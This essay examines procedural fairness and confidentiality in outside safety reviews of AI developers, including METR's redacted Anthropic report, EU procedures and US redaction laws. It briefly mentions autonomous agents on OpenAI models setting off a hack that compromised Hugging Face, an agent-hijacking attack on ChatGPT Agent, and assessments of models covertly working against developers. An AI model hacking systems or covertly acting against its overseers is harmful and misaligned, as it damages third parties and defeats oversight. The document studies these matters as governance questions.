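# Procedural Rights in Confidential Safety Reviews of AI Developers

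## What a confidential safety review is and who takes part

In a confidential safety review, outside assessors examine an AI developer, meaning a company that builds advanced AI models, using material the public does not see. They may test its models, read its internal records or question its staff before reporting on how safe its systems and practices are. The usual reason for confidentiality, given in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), is that many details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them, so publication alone cannot give outsiders well-founded trust. Procedural rights are the rules of fair treatment in such a review. They determine what the company may keep from readers, whether it may see the evidence against it, and how it may reply or appeal. Assessors need similar rights when someone judges their own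 work or standing.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, published a review on 5 November 2026 in which most of these interests conflicted. Its staff had spent about eleven weeks studying data from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and had interviewed employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gave METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended these redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. He wrote that the details were commercially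 sensitive and risked showing other developers how to go faster, but he accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. METR had also judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration, and readers cannot consult the evidence that would show which account is right.

### Five kinds of review

Reviews differ most in who orders them and in what can follow from a bad finding.

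| Kind of review | Who orders it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation under contract | The developer, which engages an assessor for a limited task | A published result; a fix or a later release, if the developer chooses |
| Embedded assessment | The developer, which admits assessors for weeks or months | Published reports; changes inside the company, if the developer chooses |
| Audit required by statute | A legislature, which obliges the developer to engage an auditor | Whatever penalties the statute provides |
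| Voluntary government testing | A government institute and the developer, by agreement | Repairs to the model or product |
| European Commission evaluation | The Commission, by decision | A fine, and in urgent cases a measure that keeps the model off the market |

Contracts govern most of the access that developers now grant to non-public material, and Brundage and colleagues observed that the public rarely sees the terms. METR (2026), an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, is an exception. In it, METR disclosed that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the post. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it access to models and free use of them. The engagements can be very short. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*,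 SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release and received four. Under a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

An embedded assessment gives assessors more time and brings them inside the company. Apollo Research, for example, is to place a team of six at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. The distinction between embedded assessments and contract work is not sharp. METR's eleven weeks with Anthropic look much like an embedded assessment, yet McCandlish described them as separate from Anthropic's programme of embedded evaluators. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will also embed researchers at OpenAI, but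 their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own staff, and the newsletter thezvi remarked that this looks a lot like ordinary contract work.

In both of these arrangements, the developer can refuse, or decline to invite the assessor back, but a statutory audit removes that choice. Illinois has enacted SB 315, which requires outside audits. The federal Frontier Act, still a bill, would require larger developers to undergo an annual independent compliance audit and place the very largest under a further auditing regime, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators, and that only a legal mandate, including one on how extensive evaluations should be, would change this.

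Governments also test models by agreement with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's voluntary arrangements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. The American team found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The team at first thought they were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The resulting attack succeeded about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach. This account is OpenAI's own, and it presents the episode as a success of cooperation.

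The last kind of review takes place under European law. The EU AI Act empowers the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models and to fine the companies that provide them. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, the Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), took effect on 10 August 2026 and sets out the procedure. It covers the steps from access to the model through to the developer's reply to the Commission's preliminary findings, the written case that the developer receives before a decision. The Commission may demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have, whereas an assessor working under contract can neither insist on that access nor impose a fine.

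### What each party wants kept secret and wants known

Sometimes one organisation examines a developer and another reaches the judgement. In contract and embedded reviews, an assessor such as METR usually does both. In a European case, independent experts may carry out the evaluation, but the Commission decides what follows from it, so the Commission is the reviewing body. The assessed party is whoever the judgement may go against. This is usually the developer, but an expert whose independence a developer disputes before the Commission is also an assessed party.

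Developers want outsiders to confirm their claims. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gave the aim as building trust in the company's own evaluations. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, described assessors who check a developer's existing tests, apply their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. It said these assessments complement a company's internal processes and do not replace them. Developers want to hide anything a competitor could use. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, they worry that embedded staff will carry proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the assessors and barring an assessor embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Anthropic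 and OpenAI are also both seeking very large valuations, so an unwelcome finding can cost money even if it reveals no secret. Outsiders cannot always tell which of these worries led to a redaction.

Assessors want readers to know their findings and the limits of their evidence. In September more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter from evaluators that called for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. But assessors also hope companies will let them in again, which can conflict with informing readers. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected which redactions it contested. A company can therefore influence a report without asking for any cuts.

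A public authority also has information to protect. The Commission may require a developer to switch off logging that would record how the Commission uses the model, presumably because a company that could watch the tests could prepare for them. The Commission also withholds its internal documents from the developer, but it may disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. Other companies supply some of its evidence. For example, a business that builds a product on a developer's model can lodge a complaint about that developer. The business may well not want the developer to read its commercial documents, but the Commission must warn those who supply evidence that the developer may gain access to it.

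Employees often know where assessors should look. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that conversations with them show assessors their blind spots. Employees who talk may want their observations to reach the assessor without their names reaching their employer. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which would weaken a review that relies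 on interviews.

The public (users, investors, insurers, legislators and anyone else the technology may affect) wants to know how large the risks are and how far to believe the answer. It has little stake in a developer's commercial secrets but does have one in keeping dangerous technical details out of circulation, so McCandlish's argument about a road map deserves a hearing even from people who do not care about Anthropic's profits. Brundage and colleagues proposed giving summaries or redacted versions to outsiders, and full reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators. At least somebody besides the assessor and the company's managers would then see the evidence, but the public would depend on those people to act.

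### Material, identities and deliberations

People arguing about confidentiality in these reviews often fail to distinguish between the material the assessors examined, the identities of the people and companies involved, and the reviewing body's deliberations. A party can have a good claim to keep one of these secret but not the others.

The material under review includes training data, test results, model internals and records of incidents. Most of the disputes of 2026, including the one over Anthropic's cuts to the METR report, are about this material. They arise because, as a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters, information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be what a reader needs to judge a risk.

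Protecting a participant's identity is separate from keeping material secret. In the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR offered companies a silent exit, the option of leaving the review without the public learning that they had taken part. The pilot handled secret material separately, through a redaction summary statement in which the assessor tells readers whether anything important to its conclusions was removed. An employee who asks an assessor for anonymity also wants their identity protected. The facts they report can often still appear, unless those facts are specific enough to identify the employee.

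Deliberations are the discussions, drafts, votes and disagreements that come before a conclusion. Official examples include the internal documents of the Commission, the scientific panel and the other bodies that advise it. Private assessors also deliberate, and they sometimes disclose part of their deliberations. When METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, reported on a security incident at OpenAI, they disclosed that they had edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They added that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls. This disclosure revealed no trade secrets and gave readers information they could not have got from the findings.

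A reason for keeping one part of a review secret does not automatically justify keeping the other parts secret. Commercial sensitivity may justify withholding a training method, but not how an assessor weighed the evidence about it. Fear of retaliation may justify withholding an employee's name, but not a benchmark score. In the Anthropic case, the names were public but most of the material was not. METR disclosed some of its reasoning, telling readers that its view of possible bottlenecks had changed during the assessment and that it had little confidence in its conclusion about them. This disclosure was more valuable because most of the evidence was withheld, and without it the public would have received only METR's verdict.

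### How the question became pressing in 2026

METR and Redwood investigated the July incident in which autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models set off a hack that compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators had planned two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Short visits at a developer's invitation were poorly suited to investigating events on this scale.

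On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the industry in an essay to slow its pace and pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. He said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching pledge the same day and promised "employee-like access". Within days OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence". Anthropic soon named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture already had a separate commercial relationship with Anthropic to promote business use of its AI tools, and NPR found no mention of the possible conflict of interest in either company's press release.

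The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump signed the one-page document with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. One of its four safety measures is a commitment to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing safety practices. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories did not set out how anyone should conduct the reviews, so a company could honour the commitment with an employee-like embedded team or with a short test on its own terms.

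Developers and evaluators then negotiated the terms privately, and by October they were disputing who would control publication. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of embedded assessments. In a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company said that these efforts also supported its commitments under the Accord. That may well be true, as thezvi conceded, since the Accord requires so little. The agreements fall short of Altman's September pledge, with narrower access than an employee has, and several safety researchers said so at once. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

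## When a reviewed party is owed a fair procedure

A fair procedure follows two old rules. The decision-maker must hear the party it may rule against, and nobody may judge their own case. Lawyers often call these rules *audi alteram partem* (hear the other side) and *nemo judex in causa sua*. Both govern how a reviewing body reaches its finding, so a developer that has had a full hearing before impartial judges can still rightly lose.

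A fair hearing requires that the developer know the reviewing body's case against it and have a chance to respond early enough to change the result. The rule against judging one's own cause also covers more than bribery and open prejudice. Craig (2021), in *Article 41*, explains that EU institutions must be free of personal bias and must also offer enough guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt about their impartiality. These standards do not bind private assessors, but they are a useful test of them. An honest assessor whose parent company does business with the developer, as Faculty's does with Anthropic, might be free of personal bias and still leave legitimate doubt.

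### Why a company should get a hearing

The most practical reason for a hearing is that it catches mistakes. Early in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memorandum, and the main concern in it was that Anthropic could switch off or alter its software in the middle of a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. Judge Rita Lin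 concluded that Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" the misunderstanding, but nobody gave it the chance, and it learned the factual basis for the designation only by suing.

That was a government sanction, not a safety review, but an assessor can misunderstand a developer's systems in a similar way. The developer's engineers are usually the easiest people to ask.

A hearing helps less when the parties agree on the facts. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation, which Hegseth had made under a different statute. Huamani's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority relied on restrictions that Anthropic admits to building into its Claude models. A reply from Anthropic would probably not have settled whether such restrictions are a danger. Similarly, a developer in a safety review can show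 that an assessor used the wrong test settings far more easily than it can show that a risk is acceptable.

The other reason for a hearing is that people who act against someone owe that person reasons and a chance to answer, even when they are sure of being right. If a parole board turns down a prisoner on excellent evidence but does not explain why, the prisoner still has a complaint. It is less clear that a company has a complaint of this kind, since it has no dignity to injure. Craig notes, though, that European law gives companies the same right to be heard as individuals. American judges have been less sympathetic. When the Washington court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed the military's needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States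 Department of War*. According to longform.social, the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm but thought its interests seemed primarily financial.

The American view is more convincing when applied to the company itself. But an employee whose judgement a report criticises can be owed reasons as a person. Officials also owe the public an account of how they use their power. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, and retaliation is harder to hide when officials must give their reasons beforehand. Apart from these cases, the strength of a developer's claim to a hearing depends mainly on how many errors the hearing would prevent and how much harm those errors would do.

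### Mathews v. Eldridge and Article 41

American courts weigh such claims with a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, decided in 1976. A state agency had concluded that a man named Eldridge was no longer disabled, and his benefits stopped. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to an evidentiary hearing first. The Court disagreed, after considering three factors:

- the private interest that the official action will affect;
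- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how far a further safeguard would probably lower it;
- the government's interest, including the cost and burden of that safeguard.

The agency's procedure already gave claimants like Eldridge a summary of the evidence and let them answer in writing before benefits ended. Afterwards they could have a full hearing, with back-payment if they won. The dispute was therefore about the value of one more safeguard. The Court used no formula, but one can write the comparison as (p₀ − p₁) × L > C, where p₀ is the chance of a wrong decision without the safeguard, p₁ the chance with it, L the loss that a wrong decision causes, and C the total burden the safeguard imposes.

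Lin applied the three factors to Anthropic. The company stood to lose its good name and its right to compete for federal work, and it estimated the lost revenue at billions of dollars in 2026 alone. Damage to its reputation would not have entitled it to a fair procedure without the loss of a legal benefit, a requirement American lawyers call "stigma-plus". The risk of error was serious because the memorandum rested on a misunderstanding. The government also showed no urgent need to act first, as it might when a suspected terrorist group could move its money before officials freeze it.

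In the Washington case, by contrast, the appeals court held that Hegseth had stayed within the Constitution, even though the reasons came late there too. The designation took effect immediately, but Anthropic (2026) told the court that it had received one document on 4 March and the written determination only on 19 March. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as open in November.

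European law starts from a list of rights. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, in the text that the European Union (2016) published, entitles every person to impartial and fair treatment by EU institutions within a reasonable time. It includes:

- a hearing before any individual measure that would affect the person adversely;
- access to the person's own file, subject to legitimate confidentiality and business secrecy;
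- reasons for the decision.

Article 41 also obliges the Union to compensate for any damage its institutions cause. Under *Mathews*, a party has to show that a safeguard's benefits justify the burden it imposes, whereas under Article 41 the party already has the safeguard and the argument is about its limits. This makes the European position more predictable for a developer. Both sets of rules bind only public bodies. Article 41 covers a Commission decision about one developer's model, but not a general rule for all developers or a report by METR. In a review under contract, a developer or assessor that wants these protections has to negotiate for them.

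### A worked example

Suppose a reviewing body intends to order a 30-day hold on a new model. All figures here are invented. The hold costs the developer $2 million a day, so a mistaken hold costs $60 million. The body is wrong 10% of the time without a reply from the developer, and a written reply lowers this to 4%. The reply takes a week and costs $100,000 in staff time.

The developer's reply saves an average of $3.6 million (6% of $60 million), or $3.5 million after staff costs. But in 90% of cases the hold was right from the start, and waiting a week leaves a dangerous model in use. If the expected harm from that week is H million dollars, hearing the developer first is worth 3.5 − 0.9H million dollars, which is positive only if H is below about 3.9.

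The body could also impose the hold at once and hear the developer during the first week. A developer whose reply succeeds then loses $14 million instead of $60 million. The average gain falls to $2.66 million (6% of $46 million, minus $100,000), but correct holds start on time.

| Harm expected if a correct hold starts a week late | Gain from a reply before the hold | Gain from a reply during the hold |
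|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | $3.05 million | $2.66 million |
| $2 million | $1.70 million | $2.66 million |
| $10 million | −$5.50 million | $2.66 million |

Hearing the developer first is the better choice only while H, the expected harm from a week's delay, is below about $930,000. Doubling the developer's daily loss raises that threshold to about $1.9 million, and a reply that removed every error would raise it to about $1.6 million. H can vary far more than the threshold does. It may be very small if the worst a model does is give poor legal advice, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 billion disaster during the week would alone put it at $10 million.

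The example overstates the benefit of the reply by assuming that the developer never persuades the reviewing body to drop a correct hold, which a company with good lawyers will sometimes do. Nobody knows the true error rates of safety reviews either, so a reviewing body could use this arithmetic to see what its decision depends on, but not to get a precise answer.

### Should rights grow with the consequences?

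The consequences of a finding against a developer can be roughly ranked by severity, from private advice to a fine. A natural proposal is that the developer's rights should increase with the severity.

| Consequence | What the developer loses | Can a later correction undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice | Staff time, if it acts on the advice | Almost entirely |
| Published criticism | Reputation, and perhaps customers or investors | Poorly, since many readers never see the correction |
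| Refused certificate | Any contracts or permissions that depend on the certificate | In part |
| Market restriction | Sales, and possibly its lead over competitors | In part |
| Fine | Money | Largely, by repayment |

There is a good case for the proposal, because procedures take time and money, and an assessor who had to hold a hearing before every suggestion would make fewer suggestions. Courts already reason roughly this way. By 1976 the U.S. Supreme Court had required something close to a trial in only one such case, which concerned welfare payments. The Washington appeals court requires less for the Pentagon's public list of "Chinese military companies", which makes a company ineligible for certain government contracts. Unless there is a particular need for urgency, officials must notify the company, disclose their unclassified material and let the company answer at least in writing.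 Before the European Commission fines a developer, its implementing regulation gives the developer at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages.

The proposal's rungs are a poor measure of harm. The Commission can repay a fine that a court later annuls, but nobody can make readers forget a false accusation. A small fine may also hurt a developer less than a report that frightens its investors. The stigma-plus test has the same defect, since it treats a purely reputational loss, however large, as too little to require a hearing.

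In urgent cases, the Commission may keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, on a prima facie finding, meaning one based on evidence that looks sufficient at first sight. The regulation sets no minimum reply period for such an order, although Article 41 still binds the Commission. A developer thus has a more definite right of reply against a fine than against a ban that might cost it much more. This too is hard to reconcile with a ladder on which rights grow at each rung. It is easier to defend by the reasoning in the worked example, where the danger of waiting determines whether the hearing comes before or after the measure.

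Findings can also be put to more serious uses later. An assessor's private remark may reappear in a published report, which a regulator may then use as evidence. A developer that could object only at the last stage would be arguing against a conclusion that several people had already accepted.

The proposal is therefore right that a private suggestion needs less procedure than a ban, but it should guarantee an impartial assessor and a chance to correct factual errors at every level of intervention, because these safeguards take little effort and errors spread. Beyond this minimum, a developer should have more rights the more it could irreversibly lose, and when it can exercise them should depend on how dangerous it is to wait.

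### When the developer controls access

Eldridge faced an agency that could stop his income, and the right to see and answer its evidence gave him a little power against a much stronger opponent. In a voluntary review, the developer is often the stronger side. It decides whether the review happens, and Brundage and colleagues observed that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. In 2026, Anthropic was the weaker party when the Pentagon punished it before explaining why, but the stronger party in the METR review, where it removed most of the strongest evidence from a report about its own work.

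Giving such a developer the rights of a benefit claimant could add to its power. It could use a long reply period to delay a report until after a product launch. Access to the assessor's notes might reveal which employees had talked, and an appeal would give the developer another chance to wear down a nonprofit with few lawyers. The developer also needs these rights less than Eldridge did, because it can decline to invite the assessor again. If its contract includes an approval right, which lets it stop a report or passage from being published, the developer is to that extent the judge of its own cause, and the second of the old rules protects the public against that.

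Developers can reasonably reply that assessors make mistakes too, and that a published mistake can cost a company heavily. METR and Redwood's heavy use of AI agents at OpenAI left room for error. Controlling access doesn't help a developer once a false finding is public, and the developer may be unable to rebut it without revealing confidential material. Eldridge would have received back-payment if he had won, but few assessors could compensate a company of Anthropic's size. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the Pentagon's label cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation ahead of a planned share offering. This is weak evidence of what a critical report would cost, because the figure comes from the company and the label barred it from military contracts. Even so, a false finding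 just before a share offering could plausibly do great damage.

This is a strong argument for letting the developer correct errors, but it does not justify control over the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues proposed defined points at which a company can correct facts, supply missing evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions. Where appropriate, the final record would include the company's responses, so that readers could see its objections and how the auditors dealt with them. Remaining disputes would go to arbitration or a similar process that did not significantly delay the audit. Under such a scheme, a developer should get a correction if it shows that an assessor tested the wrong version of a model, but if it only disagrees with the assessor's judgement of the risk, it can publish its objection.

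A developer has a stronger claim to a fair procedure when it cannot refuse the review, as in a statutory audit, or when an authority uses findings from a voluntary review. If the Commission relied on a METR report to justify a fine, the developer would be entitled to answer that evidence before the Commission, even if it had waived any right of reply when it agreed to METR's review.

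## Which information a developer may keep confidential

Developers that open their records to assessors usually ask to withhold four kinds of information from readers: trade secrets, information that would help an attacker, personal data, and findings that are merely embarrassing. There are good reasons to protect the first three, but they rarely justify withholding a whole report. Embarrassment alone is not a good reason, but a company can easily present an embarrassing finding as one of the other three kinds.

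### Telling a secret from an embarrassment

Directive 2016/943 defines a trade secret for the whole EU. Margoni and King (2026) summarise the definition as requiring that information be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and be subject to reasonable protective measures. A training method that a developer has never published and only a few engineers can access would normally qualify. It probably would not qualify if the developer had described it at a conference or left it in a folder that every contractor could read.

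The case for keeping information secret because it would help an attacker covers unrepaired vulnerabilities and jailbreaks (ways to get a model past its safeguards). It does not depend on the developer's profits, and it applies to assessors too. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department, ISED, advises evaluators not to publish jailbreak methods or test questions whose answers explain how to make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It recommends that they instead explain how they built and validated the test, possibly with synthetic examples.

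In EU law, personal data means any information about an identifiable person. In a safety review, it might be a customer's conversation in a test transcript or an engineer's name in an internal message. Readers seldom need these details to judge a risk, so removing them loses little useful information.

Embarrassing findings are harder to separate from the rest because the definition of a trade secret can seem to cover them. Suppose a test shows that a model's safeguards fail half the time. The result is secret, the company guards it, and the secrecy is worth money if customers would leave if they knew. A better criterion is what a reader could do with the information. A competitor could copy a training method, an attacker could use a jailbreak, and a stalker could find a named employee. A finding is merely embarrassing if readers could only think worse of the developer and act on that opinion,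 by cancelling a contract or calling for regulation. Much of the point of publishing a safety review is to let people react in these ways.

Another way to test a confidentiality claim is to ask whether the developer would also withhold the opposite result. A company that would advertise a failure rate of 2% cannot reasonably call the same measurement a trade secret when the rate is 50%, but it can for its training method, which it would keep secret in either case. The test gives the wrong answer for unrepaired vulnerabilities, because a developer would announce that it had none but has a sound reason to hide one that exists. That reason covers only the details an attacker needs, so the developer can usually publish the severity of the problem immediately and more information after fixing it.

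Even careful writers sometimes confuse security risks with reputational ones. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes both leaked bypass strategies and damage to a company's reputation if worrying model behaviour became public in its list of security risks from giving assessors deeper access. Both harm the company, but only the leaked strategies make anyone else less safe. A developer that redacted information for both reasons and labelled both as security would mislead its readers.

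### What recipients must do with the material

Article 78 of the AI Act requires European authorities to keep confidential the material a developer gives them. *Recital 167*, the part of the Act's preamble that explains this duty, extends it to everyone involved in applying the Act. They should protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, as well as public and national security and the effective implementation of the Act. However, Margoni and King point out that Article 78 expressly makes confidentiality subject to the limits of the trade secrets directive, which permits some disclosures in the public interest. Article 78 therefore does not guarantee that a developer's secrets will never be disclosed.

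Independent experts who evaluate a model for the Commission have further duties under Article 3 of Regulation 2026/1755. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether that person or organisation has information security protocols or access to them. The expert must commit to keeping sensitive information confidential, intact and available to the Commission, and must maintain appropriate security throughout the appointment. Article 3 also binds experts to the professional secrecy rule in the EU treaties and applies Article 78(2) to them. If an expert's safeguards prove inadequate, the Commission may end the appointment. Article 3 provides no other penalty, and ending the appointment does not reverse the disclosure of information such as a training method.

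Prevention matters more, and it has to cover what assessors can infer as well as what they read. Charnock and colleagues note that an assessor who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to infer its size and architecture. They recommend safeguards that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person's role requires, and on-site reading rooms. Articles 78 and 3 generally don't cover private assessors working under contract, so the developer has to write such safeguards into its agreement with them.

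The Commission may also keep information about its evaluation from the developer. Under Article 2(3), it can have logging disabled, including any measure that could track or record its access to a model, but only to the extent necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A log of the test questions would be valuable to a developer. ISED explains that later models can be trained on such questions, or on synthetic data generated from them, and that the test then no longer shows how a model handles new situations.

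However, using this power could remove audit trails, which are one of the safeguards that Charnock and colleagues recommend. Without a log, a developer might not be able to tell whether an expert had copied something or an intruder had used the expert's account. The Commission could have the developer stop recording prompts and answers but keep a record of who connected and how much data left the system. The limit in Article 2(3) seems to favour this narrower approach.

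### Proving a claim under Article 9

A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) objected that under Article 78 companies can claim trade secrecy with little evidence, and that the mere assertion is often enough to obstruct access. Article 9 of the Regulation, adopted a year later, gives the Commission a way to test such claims. It applies to anyone whose documents the Commission obtains for its proceedings, including a business that has complained about a developer. The steps are:

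1. **Identify the secret.** The Commission may require the company to mark the documents, statements or passages that it considers confidential, and to name the people or companies for whom they are confidential.
2. **Substantiate the claim.** The Commission may set a deadline for the company to justify confidentiality for each document, or each part of one.
3. **Supply a non-confidential version.** By a deadline the Commission sets, the company redacts the document in a clear and intelligible way.
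4. **Describe each redaction.** The company gives a concise description of every piece of information that it has removed, without revealing the secret.
5. **Object to disclosure.** If the Commission concludes that it may disclose something despite the company's claim, it informs the company, which has one week to object.

As an invented example, suppose the Commission asks a developer to justify its redactions in an internal memo about a new model.

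| Passage in the memo | Reason the developer could give | Description that replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Proportions of each kind of training data | Rivals could copy them, and only twelve employees have access | "Proportions of data types used in training" |
| A prompt that defeats the biology safeguards | Attackers could use it, and the repair is unfinished | "Text of a prompt that bypasses a safeguard" |
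| Name of the engineer who found the prompt | Personal data that the Commission's case does not depend on | "Name of an employee" |
| "The results are much worse than we told the board" | None that concerns rivals, attackers or personal data | None, because the sentence stays in |

Judging confidentiality claims document by document makes it harder for a developer to withhold the last passage just because the others are confidential. If the developer could claim confidentiality for the whole memo, it would never have to give a reason for withholding that passage.

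If the company does not comply with these requests, the Commission may, but need not, treat the information as not confidential. A missed deadline therefore does not automatically make a jailbreak public, but the rule still gives companies a strong reason to answer in detail.

The Commission can reject a confidentiality claim if it decides that the information was never confidential, or that it is confidential but an overriding interest justifies disclosure. If the company does not object within one week, the Commission can disclose the information. If the company does object, the Commission may adopt a reasoned decision that sets a disclosure date at least one week after notifying the company, which presumably leaves time to go to court. A company can ask to extend a deadline set by the Commission, but the Regulation itself fixes the one-week period for objections. A week is very little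 time for a small business with one lawyer and many documents.

Article 9 does not fully answer the objection raised on Oxford Law Blogs. It covers only material that the Commission obtains for proceedings it has opened, and most of its steps begin only if the Commission asks. Until then, a company's confidentiality label may go unchallenged. A separate provision governs the developer's access to other people's documents.

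### Redacting documents for the public in California and New York

American state laws deal with documents that developers must publish themselves. California's SB 53 (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new model, a report that summarises their risk assessments. A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law, but not merely to avoid embarrassment. The legal compliance ground presumably covers personal data protected by privacy statutes.

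A developer that redacts information must state in the published version what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. For example, it could label a redaction "training method, removed to protect a trade secret." A black bar alone would not be enough, unless even a general description would reveal the secret. The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

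New York's RAISE Act now has nearly the same rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (December 2025) described an earlier version, which required an independent audit every year and made developers give the attorney general and the state's homeland security division access to unredacted safety protocols. The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed those provisions and adopted California's grounds for redaction, its duty to describe and justify redactions, and its five-year retention period. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

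The change weakened the check on redactions. A developer that must hand over the full text knows that an official may compare it with the redacted version. Both states now require the developer to keep the full text, but the redaction provisions do not require anyone to look at it. An attorney general could presumably demand it in an investigation, but would first need a reason for suspicion. In New York, incident reports and assessments of risks from internal model use are also exempt from the public records law, so a journalist cannot get them from the state office that receives them.

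Neither state's redaction rules apply to what a developer leaves out of a summary. Since the reports on new models need only summarise the risk assessments, a company can omit an awkward result without a visible redaction that others could question. Both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should cover the worst omissions. But both exempt good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, and much selective summarising would probably qualify.

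### METR's check on Anthropic's redactions

An outsider who reads the full text can supply some of the scrutiny that these state laws lack. Anthropic tried this in 2025 with a report on sabotage risk, the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It gave METR both the unredacted report and the version it planned to publish, and asked METR to comment publicly on the differences. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the redactions by four criteria:

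- their general nature and scope;
- whether METR agreed with the reasons that Anthropic gave publicly;
- whether they struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency;
- whether the missing information mattered to any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

The redactions were relatively small and covered details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ across generations, and how far some internal research had progressed. Anthropic cited commercial sensitivity and the risk of misuse. METR agreed that these reasons applied to the redacted passages and found the balance reasonable. It also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred, so readers could be more confident that there were no hidden cuts.

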